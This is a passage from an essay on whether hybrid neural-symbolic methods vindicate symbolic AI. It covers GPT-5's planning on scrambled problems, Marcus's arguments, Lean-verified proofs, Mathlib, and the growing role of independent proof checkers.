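GPT-5 had matched a program built only for planning. It lost about a quarter of its successes when the names carried no meaning, whereas GPT-4 lost nearly all of its successes. This shows that GPT-5's planning was not purely formal, though people would probably do worse on the scrambled problems too, and using names is sensible because they are usually informative in real work. GPT-5 is more than a year behind the best models of December 2026, which can work through much longer tasks, so these figures are more likely to understate than overstate what language models can now do.

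LAMA still has the advantages that it runs on an ordinary processor and that its plans are correct by construction if the problem is described correctly, whereas a language model's plan has to be checked. An agent can also combine the two approaches by writing the formal description and running a planner on it. In another 2025 study, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write heuristics for new subjects as short programs, which an ordinary search program then used. It solved many more problems with them than with the standard heuristics that planning researchers had refined over decades. Lighthill had complained that people always had to supply the knowledge that narrows a search, but here a network supplied it in a form that people can read.

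### Whether hybrids vindicate the symbolic side

Gary Marcus, who had proposed joining Cyc to a language model, has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbolic components to reason reliably. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run programs. After OpenAI released 722 papers, Marcus (2026) asked in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* whether the model had produced its proofs in one attempt, with "the symbolic system Lean" checking them afterward, or had used Lean repeatedly while writing them. OpenAI had not said which. He thought the results might be a step toward general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean in a subject where answers are easy to verify.

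In *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) make a general case for hybrids of neural and symbolic methods, in which each side is supposed to cover the other's weaknesses. Their own hybrid uses a relative of Smolensky's tensor products to solve visual puzzles about colored grids. It solved 3.0 percent of a standard test set. OpenAI's o3, a larger network with no such machinery built in, had already scored 75.7 percent on a private set of similar puzzles in December 2024.

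Marcus's view fits AlphaGeometry very well, since its network only suggested points and the symbolic engine made the deductions. It also fits the checking of the Riemann proof, but it fits the 2025 olympiad and the unit distance problem badly. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus later put more weight on Alpöge's guidance than on Lean, and concluded that current AI could not have found the proof by itself. That may be true of this proof, but the unit distance result came from OpenAI's model.

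Alternatively, symbols may be tools that networks have learned to use, as people did. A mathematician who writes out a long calculation or runs a computer algebra program depends on explicit symbols, but few would conclude that the mathematician's brain contains such a program. On this view, it matters whether the engineers or the network decides when to use symbols. In AlphaGeometry, engineers fixed the division of labor in advance. A current agent decides when to write Lean code or call a planner, and it learned both languages from text and practice. Anthropic's models have written Lean on a scale no human team could match. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that one of them formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, although Buzzard had been working on a formal proof himself.

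This second reading fits more of the evidence, but the tools also contain a great deal of knowledge. Mathlib, which people wrote largely by hand, now has more than 8,000 files and is roughly what Lenat wanted Cyc to be, but for one subject. The engineering claim held up badly for common sense but has held up well here, probably because mathematical definitions are exact and seldom have exceptions. Writing the library still takes judgment. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* but warn that a hasty attempt to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

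A third possibility is that explicit components are a temporary aid, as one would expect from Sutton's essay. Some have already proved temporary. General language models overtook the two 2024 olympiad systems in a year, and they matched a classical planner without calling one. Components that make up for something a network does badly, such as a fixed search procedure or a hand-written list of useful moves, seem most likely to disappear.

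Checkers have become more important over the same period, however. Even if a network never made a mistake, the people relying on it would want a reason to believe that. As proofs grow too long to read, a check by an independent program with simple, known rules is one of the few reasons available. OpenAI had its September 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow certified in Lean, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on related problems, published three results that Lean had verified. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that he held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.
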